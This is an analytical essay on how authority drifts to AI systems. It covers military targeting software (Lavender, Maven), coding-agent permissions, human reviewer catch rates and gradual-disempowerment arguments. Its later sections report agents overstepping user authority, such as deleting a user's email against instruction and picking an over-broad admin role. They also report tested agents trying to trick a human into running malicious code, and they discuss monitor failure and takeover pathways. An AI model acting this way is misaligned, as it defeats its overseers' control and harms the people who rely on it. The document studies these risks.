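| The army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target | Two anonymous officers; the military says it assesses each strike individually |

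The lecturer was "Col. Yoav", who led the AI centre of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. At Tel Aviv University in 2023, he described software that finds "dangerous people" by comparing them with lists of known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that they had used the software in the May 2021 fighting to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. His account is hard to reconcile with the military's statement that it doesn't use AI to predict who is a terrorist. But he also said that people made the final decisions, and a lecture about 2021 can't show what officers did in October 2023.

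The remaining claims are harder to judge. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the magazine's sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test such reports unless the military gives them access to its systems. The officers' account is more credible because they were describing, and in some cases defending, their own conduct, but the 20 seconds may not have been typical of other reviewers.

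### Who was really deciding

An air strike involves nominating a target, choosing which nominations to act on, and releasing a weapon. According to the officers, Lavender nominated the targets. People rarely chose among the nominations, because the threshold had largely determined which ones would be acted on. Tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a marked man came home, and the officer then marked the house for bombing. The air force released the weapons, so no weapon selected its own target.

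In Aghion and Tirole's model, E, the reviewer's chance of knowing the facts, would be close to zero here. Lavender would then have had most of the real authority over who became a target, while officers kept the formal authority. If the military's account is correct, analysts investigated each person themselves, and Lavender only gave them information to start from.

Even by the officers' account, commanders kept real authority over decisions that probably mattered more to the number of deaths. They decided that junior members were worth killing, that crews could bomb them at home with their families, and how many civilians could die in each strike. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If crews bombed ten such houses and Lavender was wrong about one of the targets, 101 civilians would die. An error-free list would spare 11 of them.

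The reported reliance on Lavender looks more like open delegation than drift, if the test is whether someone with the power to grant all the authority the system ended up with considered and approved it. The army checked a sample, knew the error rate and approved the list. But one officer said he later added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that "such decisions were not made at high levels". Whoever approved the list at one threshold may not have considered what officers would later add to it.

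### How Project Maven grew

Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI program, has a much fuller public record. In the mid-2010s, US drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using AI to search it, and a colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. According to Lawfare, a national security publication, the model was demonstrated putting a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, approved the project in April 2017.

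Maven's main product is now the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. The software combines drone video, satellite images and many other sources on one map, and nominates potential targets by drawing yellow boxes around them. A person selects a target, and the software recommends how to attack it by ranking the available aircraft and weapons on factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The person can then order the strike on the same screen and watch the result.

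CSIS and DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) record the decisions to expand or move the program.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | Work approves Project Maven, for analysing drone video |
| 2022 | The Biden administration splits Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's AI office |
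| 2023 | Maven becomes a program of record at the geospatial agency |
| May 2024 | The Pentagon signs a five-year, $480 million contract for the Smart System, initially for five military commands |
| May 2025 | The Pentagon raises the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion |
| March 2026 | Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg orders that the Smart System become a program of record by the end of September |
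| 2026 | The Pentagon requests $2.3 billion for the Smart System and a related platform for fiscal year 2027 |

A program of record has its own line in the defense budget. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop this was "as permanent a position as a program can get", so it is close to the opposite of a trial with a written end date. In October 2022, Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that Congress was holding up the transfer.

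The Smart System grew from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that by then every combatant command was using it and that it was spreading to logistics and budgeting. In November, the Coast Guard included the system in its plans (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

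Authorized officials took each step in the table, so the program's budget and reach changed by deliberate decision. But those decisions mostly concern who pays for the software, who runs it and who may use it. None of them sets how far the software may shape a decision to strike or how closely a person must examine its proposals. Meanwhile, the software's role expanded a great deal. In March 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the military could now identify a target, plan a course of action and carry it out in one system, where it had once needed eight or nine.

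Classified orders may deal with these questions. Feinberg's memo also makes "AI-enabled decision-making" the cornerstone of the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the new status could in theory lead to "doing targeting off of it", instead of having the software find targets and pass them to people for review. The official called that "a big deal". Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributed Maven's success to having "very little structure" and doubted that it would have grown so fast if it had started as a formal program.

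### Review time in recent operations

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used the Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before the software existed.

That averages one target every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken much longer because many teams work at once, and planners may have studied some of the targets for months. With 20 teams, each target could have received almost half an hour on the day itself. CSIS and DefenseScoop don't report how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took or how many proposals they refused, so readers can't calculate an approval rate from these accounts, let alone a catch rate.

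In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says the military makes sure a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This statement assigns responsibility to a person but doesn't specify what that person does before approving a strike.

Reviewers are likely to face more pressure as the rest of the process speeds up. An official at the geospatial agency told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, that large language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Suppose preparing a target once took ten hours and reviewing it took ten minutes. If software makes preparation 50 times faster, it takes 12 minutes, and the unchanged review takes up nearly half the total time. Anyone trying to save more time would look at the review next. The commander of Unit 8200, in a 2021 book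 published under a pen name, called people a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

### The case that faster tools reduce error

Supporters of these tools argue that they give people more time to think. Cukor said in 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 14 minutes for analysis. Software that halved the gathering time would add almost four hours. The Smart System also shows friendly forces and civilian populations on the same map as the target, whereas analysts once had to consult separate systems and sometimes paper printouts. A reviewer with that information has better grounds for refusing a strike. More detailed permission prompts helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers in a similar way.

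Human judgment is sometimes a poor standard too. B. told +972 Magazine that everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Nobody has published an error rate for analysts working at that scale without Lavender, so Lavender's reported error rate of 10 percent could be better or worse than theirs. But the military could also have attacked fewer people and investigated each of them properly.

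The evidence for these tools is mostly about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using the Smart System matched the performance of the main targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, so each person was doing the work of about 100. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rates. RUSI accepts that AI could make targeting more precise but finds that Israel appeared to put speed ahead of accuracy when using it in Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used there relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

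In Aghion and Tirole's model, better tools raise E, the probability that the reviewer learns the facts, but giving each reviewer more proposals lowers it. The net effect depends on what commanders do with the time the tools save. B. said his superiors shouted for more targets. Planting false targets in an exercise would show whether reviewers still catch mistakes.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

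The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, says weapon designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing and for displays that trained operators can readily understand. People who authorise or operate the weapons must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

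The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate". The main requirement is that a weapon's design allow its operators to use judgment, so a weapon can meet it even if they rarely do. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

The strictest rules apply to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once someone activates them. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before forces use it, with exceptions such as certain defences against incoming attacks. A substantially changed version needs new approval, which helps guard against gradual expansion. The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, though Lawfare reports that many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe it does.

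A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, doesn't need this senior review. Its software may find and identify potential targets, rank them and decide when to fire, provided the operator keeps control over the selection. The directive doesn't specify how much thought a selection requires. If an operator accepted every suggestion after 20 seconds, the weapon would presumably still count as semi-autonomous and not need the review. The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover software that only proposes targets.

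The official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive doesn't require an operator in the loop, because it sets out how officials can approve weapons that need no further human input.

U.S. policy on autonomous weapons may change. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

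Anthropic, whose model Claude provided the Smart System's language features, also tried to set limits. Its terms restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In 2026, the Pentagon demanded that the company drop those terms and permit "any lawful use". CSIS reports that Anthropic refused, that the Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk, and that the company challenged the label in court.

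### The reported US-China understanding

In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). No written statement after the talks included that agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

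If Bessent's description is accurate, the understanding would go further than the US directive by ruling out strike decisions made entirely by software. It apparently doesn't define what human participation involves. The reported use of Lavender would arguably comply, because an officer approved every target.

It would also be hard to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear treaties depend on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors could measure the neutrons a Soviet missile gave off to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. AI has no comparable test. Military software could record how long each officer took to approve a target, but both governments would have to share logs from classified systems. Even then, as with Utah's warrants,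 a long interval wouldn't prove that anyone had read the file.

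## What the cases share, and whether small grants add up

Most of the systems in the earlier cases would satisfy a rule that a human must take part in each decision. A doctor signed the denials, a developer clicked "allow", and, according to the officers, someone approved every target. The cases differ in how likely that person was to refuse, and in whether anyone with the power to grant all the authority the system ended up with ever considered and approved it.

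### The cases side by side

| Case | What was granted | What made it grow | Who could have refused | Did one decision approve the total? | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's allow-rules and bypass mode | Running commands without a prompt | Convenience, and rules that stay until someone deletes them | The user, and sometimes an employer | For many users, probably not | A classifier now reviews commands that broad rules had let through |
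| Claude Code's default | Starting work with a classifier as the reviewer | Anthropic's updates | Anthropic, administrators, and users who switch back | Anthropic approved the change, but not what each customer's agent could reach | Anthropic reversed it for some unattended runs |
| Code review at the company with 802 developers | Merging code that no person had reviewed | Twice as much code per reviewer | Reviewers and managers | Only for the part the company chose to automate | None reported |
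| Kiro at Amazon | An engineer's access to a live service | A role broader than Amazon expected, which the agent inherited | Whoever set up the role | Apparently not | Peer review for production access |
| The PocketOS token | Control of a whole Railway account | An unclear setup process, and a token left on a machine | PocketOS and Railway | No | A 48-hour delay before deletion |
| Microsoft's test application | Access to staff mailboxes | Nobody removed the access | The team that owned it | Unknown | Tighter security after an attack |
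| Utah's prescription trial | Renewing listed drugs | Planned phases | The state office, at each phase | Yes | The permission lapses unless the state extends it |
| Cigna's PXDX | Denying claims in batches | Denials that cost less than a real review | Medical directors, executives and regulators | Yes inside Cigna, but not by the states | Lawsuits and a California law |
| Utah's search warrants | Searches that police request | Routine approval | The judge | No | None so far |
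| SCHUFA's credit score | In effect, refusing loans | Banks that almost always followed a low score | Each bank, for its own loans | Nobody could have approved it | A court ruling |
| Lavender, as officers described it | Naming people as targets | Lower thresholds and broader definitions | Officers and commanders | The army approved the list, but perhaps not later additions | None published |
| Maven | Proposing targets and ways to attack them | Contracts and orders | Senior officials and Congress | Yes for its budget and users, but no public decision covers how closely people must check | None published |

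PocketOS is the clearest example of authority that nobody decided to grant, and Kiro is probably another. With allow-rules, whether anyone decided to grant the authority varies by user. A developer who writes a Python rule on a personal computer has the power to grant everything the rule allows, and some developers surely understand how much that is. On a company's machine, that power belongs to the employer, who may never see the settings file.

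Utah's warrants meet the test even though no AI system is involved. When a judge signs a warrant without reading it, the police officer gains real authority that the Fourth Amendment does not give to police.

The SCHUFA case shows a weakness in the test. Each bank could decide only how far to rely on the score for its own loans, not whether one company's score would settle who gets credit across Germany. If nobody has the power to grant that combined authority, nobody with that power can have approved it, so the case meets the test automatically, whether or not anyone was careless. The same will happen whenever authority builds up across many separate customers, unless a legislature or court takes up the matter.

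Drift sometimes ends when somebody openly approves the result. Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026, and five weeks later made it the default on most plans. Cat Wu of Anthropic had told Willison the month before that "almost every single person" at the company already used it (Willison 2026).

That decision settled who would check Claude's actions and ratified the loss of the prompts. It didn't ratify the permissions behind them, because Anthropic couldn't settle what Claude would be able to reach on each customer's machines. Customers can decide that for themselves. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. If whoever made that choice also looked at what the agents could reach, it was open delegation for the whole company.

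The company with 802 developers made part of its drift official when it began approving some pull requests automatically. The Pentagon likewise formalized years of growing use when it ordered that Maven's software become a permanent program. Public bodies can also refuse to endorse such changes. California's legislature and the EU's highest court both responded to routine approval by placing new duties on the companies involved.

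### Catch rates as a measure of real authority

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate's proposal prevails through the boss's ignorance with probability (1 − E)e. For an AI agent that always has something to propose, e is 1, which leaves 1 − E. If a reviewer's catch rate, *c*, stands in for E, the agent's real authority over dangerous requests is roughly

1 − c

Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous actions that formally needed their approval, so about 86 percent would have gone ahead.

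Other groups did much better. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across more than 40,000 plays, the average player missed a third of the threats. But players knew the game was testing them, and about 34 percent of the commands they saw were threats.

| Reviewer | How common bad requests were | Catch rate | Bad requests that go ahead |
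|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, after 50 or more prompts | One per session | About 5% | About 95% |
| Paid testers, overall | One per session | 13.6% | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, plainest prompt | Half | 45% | 55% |
| Yan's participants, deciding every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 40% |
| Players of Wauters's game | About a third | About 66% | About 34% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, fullest prompt | Half | 76% | 24% |
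| Claude Code's classifier | The testers' commands | 89% | 11% |

With more groups in the comparison, human reviewers still did worst where bad requests were rarest, though the tasks differ a lot.

A catch rate also overstates what a reviewer knows, because some correct refusals are guesses. In Wauters's game, 35.2 percent of players caught every threat, but only 20.8 percent did so while blocking at most one in five of the safe commands. Suppose an uninformed reviewer refuses a share *r* of requests at random. Her catch rate is then

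c = E + (1 − E)r

which gives

E = (c − r) / (1 − r)

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 8 percent of legitimate requests with the plainest prompt and 14 percent with the fullest. If those refusals were guesses, E was about 0.40 with the plainest prompt and 0.72 with the fullest. Anthropic hasn't published how often its testers refused harmless commands. If they refused about 3 percent, like real Claude Code users, E was about 0.11 overall and only 0.02 after 50 prompts. Refusing by guesswork still stops the action, so the share of harmful commands going ahead remains 86 percent, but the testers would have recognized only about one harmful command in nine.

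This is good evidence that the right to refuse gave those testers little control over dangerous commands. The 86 percent figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the authority at a company that uses it, because it covers only requests that deserve refusal, which are probably few in ordinary work. The developer still chooses the task, can interrupt, and may read the result before using it. The formula also leaves out what the agent's permissions let it affect. An agent that manages a hospital's drug orders and gets only a tenth of its requests approved may have far more authority than one that gets every request approved but can only change files in an isolated test folder.

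The figure is also for a single action. If a harmful result required five separately dangerous approvals, and the testers' approval rate applied independently to each, all five would go through about 48 percent of the time. With ten, that falls to 23 percent. On this calculation, larger harms are harder to reach by accident, because each extra step gives the reviewer another chance to notice.

This protection is weaker than the calculation suggests, because approvals aren't independent. Some people approve everything, as 7 percent of players did in Wauters's game, and ten dangerous requests are as easy to get past them as one. The calculation also assumes that every step looks dangerous, and extra steps add no protection if each one looks harmless.

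### How small grants could add up

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their institutions through many small transfers of work and judgment to AI, without any AI system trying to seize power. They think institutions serve people partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because institutions can't run without people. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can withhold their taxes or labor. Workers have received around 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and that money lets them influence what the economy produces.

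If AI systems do more of the work, this dependence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

Competition drives the process, because a company with strict human oversight has to pay reviewers and wait for them, while a rival without it can work faster. Vorwerck writes that once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, checking every command "becomes the bottleneck". The testers' low catch rate strengthens this argument, since a company loses very little protection by dropping reviewers who catch one dangerous command in seven. But each person it removes could also have refused an order, and a department that once had fifty people who might object may end up with two.

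Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the problem and use one institution to restrain another, this can just move the problem. For example, if a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer need jobs, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of the money on lobbying for looser rules, and none of this requires any single AI system to disobey anyone.

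Personal agents show how small grants could add up across users. Meta's agent, Muse, had more than 10 million account holders in the United States and Canada a month and a half after launch, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). A user who connects an email account and a credit card makes a small, reasonable decision. But if 10 million people each let an agent spend $100 a month, a few companies' models would together control $1 billion of spending a month, a total that no user considered or had the power to approve.

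The transfer of authority is also fast in AI research and development, where the stakes are high. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This work shapes later models, including the ones that will review other agents' actions. If people approve more and more of it without examining it closely, a mistake in one model could carry over into the tools people use to check the next.

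### Why they might not

The largest powers rarely come from a setting somebody forgot. Doctronic needed a signed agreement before its system could renew a prescription, and Maven needed contracts, budget requests and orders from senior officials. In the table, the authority that most clearly arose without anyone deciding to grant it covered one company's database and probably one Amazon service in one region, while the cases with the most at stake mostly began with explicit approval. Laws give particular people the power to command troops or set interest rates, so somebody would have to change or break those laws before an AI system could gain such powers by accumulating routine approvals.

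Visible failures also lead people to take some authority back. Railway added its deletion delay, Amazon introduced peer review, and California restricted how insurers use software, each after an incident or news report. These corrections were incomplete, but they counteract drift. Outages are expensive, as Amazon's retail business found, so competition doesn't always favour the company with the fewest checks.

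Ten million small grants to Muse don't amount to one large grant, either. Each agent uses one person's accounts and works for that person, who can disconnect it. The $1 billion could be used as a single sum only if something directed all the agents toward the same end. If Meta did so, the power would belong to Meta, which has executives, shareholders and regulators. That would be a serious matter, but it would be a company's power over its customers' agents, not authority that an AI system had gradually gained.

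Governments can also withdraw access quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most advanced models off the market, and they didn't return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode. An agent can't use any of its permissions while its model is unavailable, so nobody had to track down millions of permissions one by one.

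Jedlička (August 2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to gradual scenarios as a class. He names Kulveit and colleagues as a main example and argues that they describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. Societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a trend. People interpret what is happening to them, form groups, strike, vote and sometimes break machines, as English textile workers did in 1811 and 1812. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may organise more easily than the textile workers did. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so a loss of control in one need not become global and permanent.

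Jedlička's own examples limit this argument. Machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects, as Jedlička admits, and people can resist only what they notice. A new machine on the factory floor is hard to miss, but an allow-rule or a doctor's signature on an unread document is nearly invisible. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI could help a state predict and suppress revolt, though Jedlička considers their treatment of the subject too brief. Neither work estimates the strength of the opposing pressures, so the critique shows that a smooth loss of human control is less certain than it sounds, but not that people would stop it.

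The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more general reason to doubt that people will lose authority without noticing. They argue in a 2025 guide to their position, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that a long chain of events separates a more capable model from any effect on society. Somebody has to build a product, users have to learn it, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step gives people a chance to shape what happens. Their example is US air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the enormous cost of keeping it.

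They also argue that people can control AI systems without first making them share human goals, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it. An agent can't get around a bank's requirement for a second signature by improving itself. Least privilege, expiring access and Railway's deletion delay are all limits of this kind. None of them required a scientific breakthrough, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But people didn't use some of the controls they already had. Railway offered narrower tokens when PocketOS lost its database, and Amazon had a rule requiring a second person's approval.

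*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay in reply, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier tools. It also calls the idea that control needs no technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". The history of Claude Code gives some support to the first point. The slow steps that Narayanan and Kapoor describe occur when an organisation has to reorganise itself, which a software update doesn't require. Auto mode went from a preview to the default in under five months, and customers got it without having to do anything.

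### Do permissions combine?

An agent connected to four systems can carry information between six pairs of them. With ten systems there are 45 pairs, but a manager who approves the connections one at a time makes only ten decisions and may not consider any of the pairs.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment without human reviewers. They gave two small language models office tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions, and automatically approved whatever the models asked to do at the critical step. One model did something the user had forbidden in 52 of 120 runs, and the other in 58. The researchers then added software that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked any action whose combined effect would break the user's rules, or that it had too little information to judge. The number of runs with forbidden actions fell to 6 and 7, and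 each model completed only four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

Checking one step at a time would have missed most of the violations that built up over several steps. The full software detected 69 of 80 such violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of earlier steps. When they hid part of the activity instead, it detected 51, and because it blocked anything it couldn't evaluate, only about 77 percent of legitimate tasks were completed. Large companies probably resemble the test with hidden activity, since an agent's work there passes through systems with different owners and separate logs.

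So permissions do combine within a single task, and software can usually catch the result if it has access to everything. But each of these tasks involved one agent, one user and at most 15 actions, so the evidence doesn't show whether grants from thousands of users combine. That depends on whether the users' agents act together.

Agents that run on the same model may cause trouble without coordinating, because they tend to make the same mistakes. An error that affects one user in a thousand would reach 10,000 of Muse's 10 million users at about the same time. This accident would be large and perhaps very damaging, but it wouldn't give the model lasting control over the people affected.

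### Do they reach decisions that matter?

AI systems already help decide who gets medicine and, in war, whom to attack. Both sides can be partly right about these cases, because an explicit decision authorizes the system's use, and routine approval can then increase its real authority without another such decision. Someone who watches only for new laws and contracts would miss that increase.

Anthropic's 26 percent looks more like open delegation than drift, because the company measured the total, published it and knowingly left the arrangement in place. The number is uncertain because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a piece of work under human supervision isn't the same as deciding what the company adopts. Still, the share grew from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, which leaves supervisors little time to learn whether their checks work. Anthropic's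 estimate also doesn't include how often supervisors catch problems.

AI systems can also influence important decisions without being given any permission. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come to hold false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or act against their own values. Even the most common of these problems was severe in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner, apparently sent them unchanged, and came back for the next message. A few later said they regretted it.

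The rates appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but this comes only from conversations where users submitted feedback, and the kind of people who do so may have changed. Users also rated these conversations higher than average. Surplus permissions pose a similar problem, because people who are happy with an arrangement don't complain about it. But the study measured the potential for harm more than harm itself, and it concerned people's private lives. A person who lets Claude write their love letters gives up something of value but doesn't give an AI system power over anyone else.

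Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measurements of institutions, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make and the amount of money they spend without supervision. Tracking these regularly would show whether small grants are reaching important decisions, and how fast.

### Can people still take the authority back?

The harm from these grants of authority depends heavily on whether people can undo them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing over even a great many decisions isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep realistic ways to restore their control. These include the right to decide otherwise, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

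The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows that the US government still had the first of these. It's weaker evidence about the second, because the models were gone for 19 days and customers could use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. An order to withdraw every capable model for a year would test dependence much more severely. The actual order also left the underlying grants in place. Any allow-rules and access tokens that people had created for those models would presumably have worked again on 1 July, so the government stopped the agents without reversing any privilege creep.

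Jedlička is critical of gradual scenarios but describes a mechanism that favours them. Early choices can become very hard to reverse because of sunk costs, established routines and the need to stay compatible with everyone else. For example, a country that has laid thousands of miles of railway track won't easily change the distance between the rails, even if a different distance would work better.

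Something similar may be starting on a small scale in software. The company with 802 developers would need roughly twice as many reviewers, or half as many pull requests, to return to its old workload per reviewer. Either is possible, but both get harder with every month of growth. Anthropic says that Garner Health's development process no longer depends on manually maintained lists of permitted commands. That probably improves the process, but going back would require somebody to write the lists again.

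Withdrawing access is even harder if the people who used to do the work have left or lost the skill. There is little direct evidence yet on how quickly this happens. In most of the cases here, people could have withdrawn the access within a day and with modest disruption, but nobody saw a reason to. For now, access survives more often because of neglect than because organisations depend on it, though they could come to depend on it if they build their routines around access they never meant to keep.

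### Would agents use it against their principals?

Agents regularly do more than their users have allowed. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority users had granted in 19.2 percent of cases, over thousands of test runs. It also describes how Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026 and told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. The agent had worked properly for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory. It began deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

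Yue had explicitly refused permission in advance, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete her messages. Her instruction was the only limit, and it was stored inside the system it was supposed to restrain. Read-only access would have protected the messages even if the agent forgot the instruction, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for limits outside the AI.

A similar incident happened inside Anthropic. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. A classifier blocked the action. Otherwise, Claude would have created privilege creep by itself in one step.

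These agents overstepped while trying to finish an assigned task, not by turning on the person who assigned it. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a more worrying finding by the UK's AI Security Institute. In tests, agents from both companies took unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a human into running malicious code. An agent that deceives people to get an action through deliberately undermines the approval process, which lowers E in Aghion and Tirole's terms. Testers set up these situations to see what agents might do, so the result shows that this behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use.

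Whether small grants add up depends partly on why agents overstep. Agents that overstep to finish their users' tasks do so in unrelated ways, such as deleting emails or choosing an overly broad role. The damage can be severe, but these actions don't combine to give the agents more control. Agents that consistently used their access to gain more access, or to avoid correction, could turn scattered permissions into lasting control, and people who approve most of the dangerous requests they see would struggle to stop them.

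Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose control even to systems that do exactly what each user asks, because competition removes the people who might have asked for something else. Evidence that agents are obedient would therefore weaken the case that AI systems will take authority for themselves, but it would do much less to address the worry that people will give it away.
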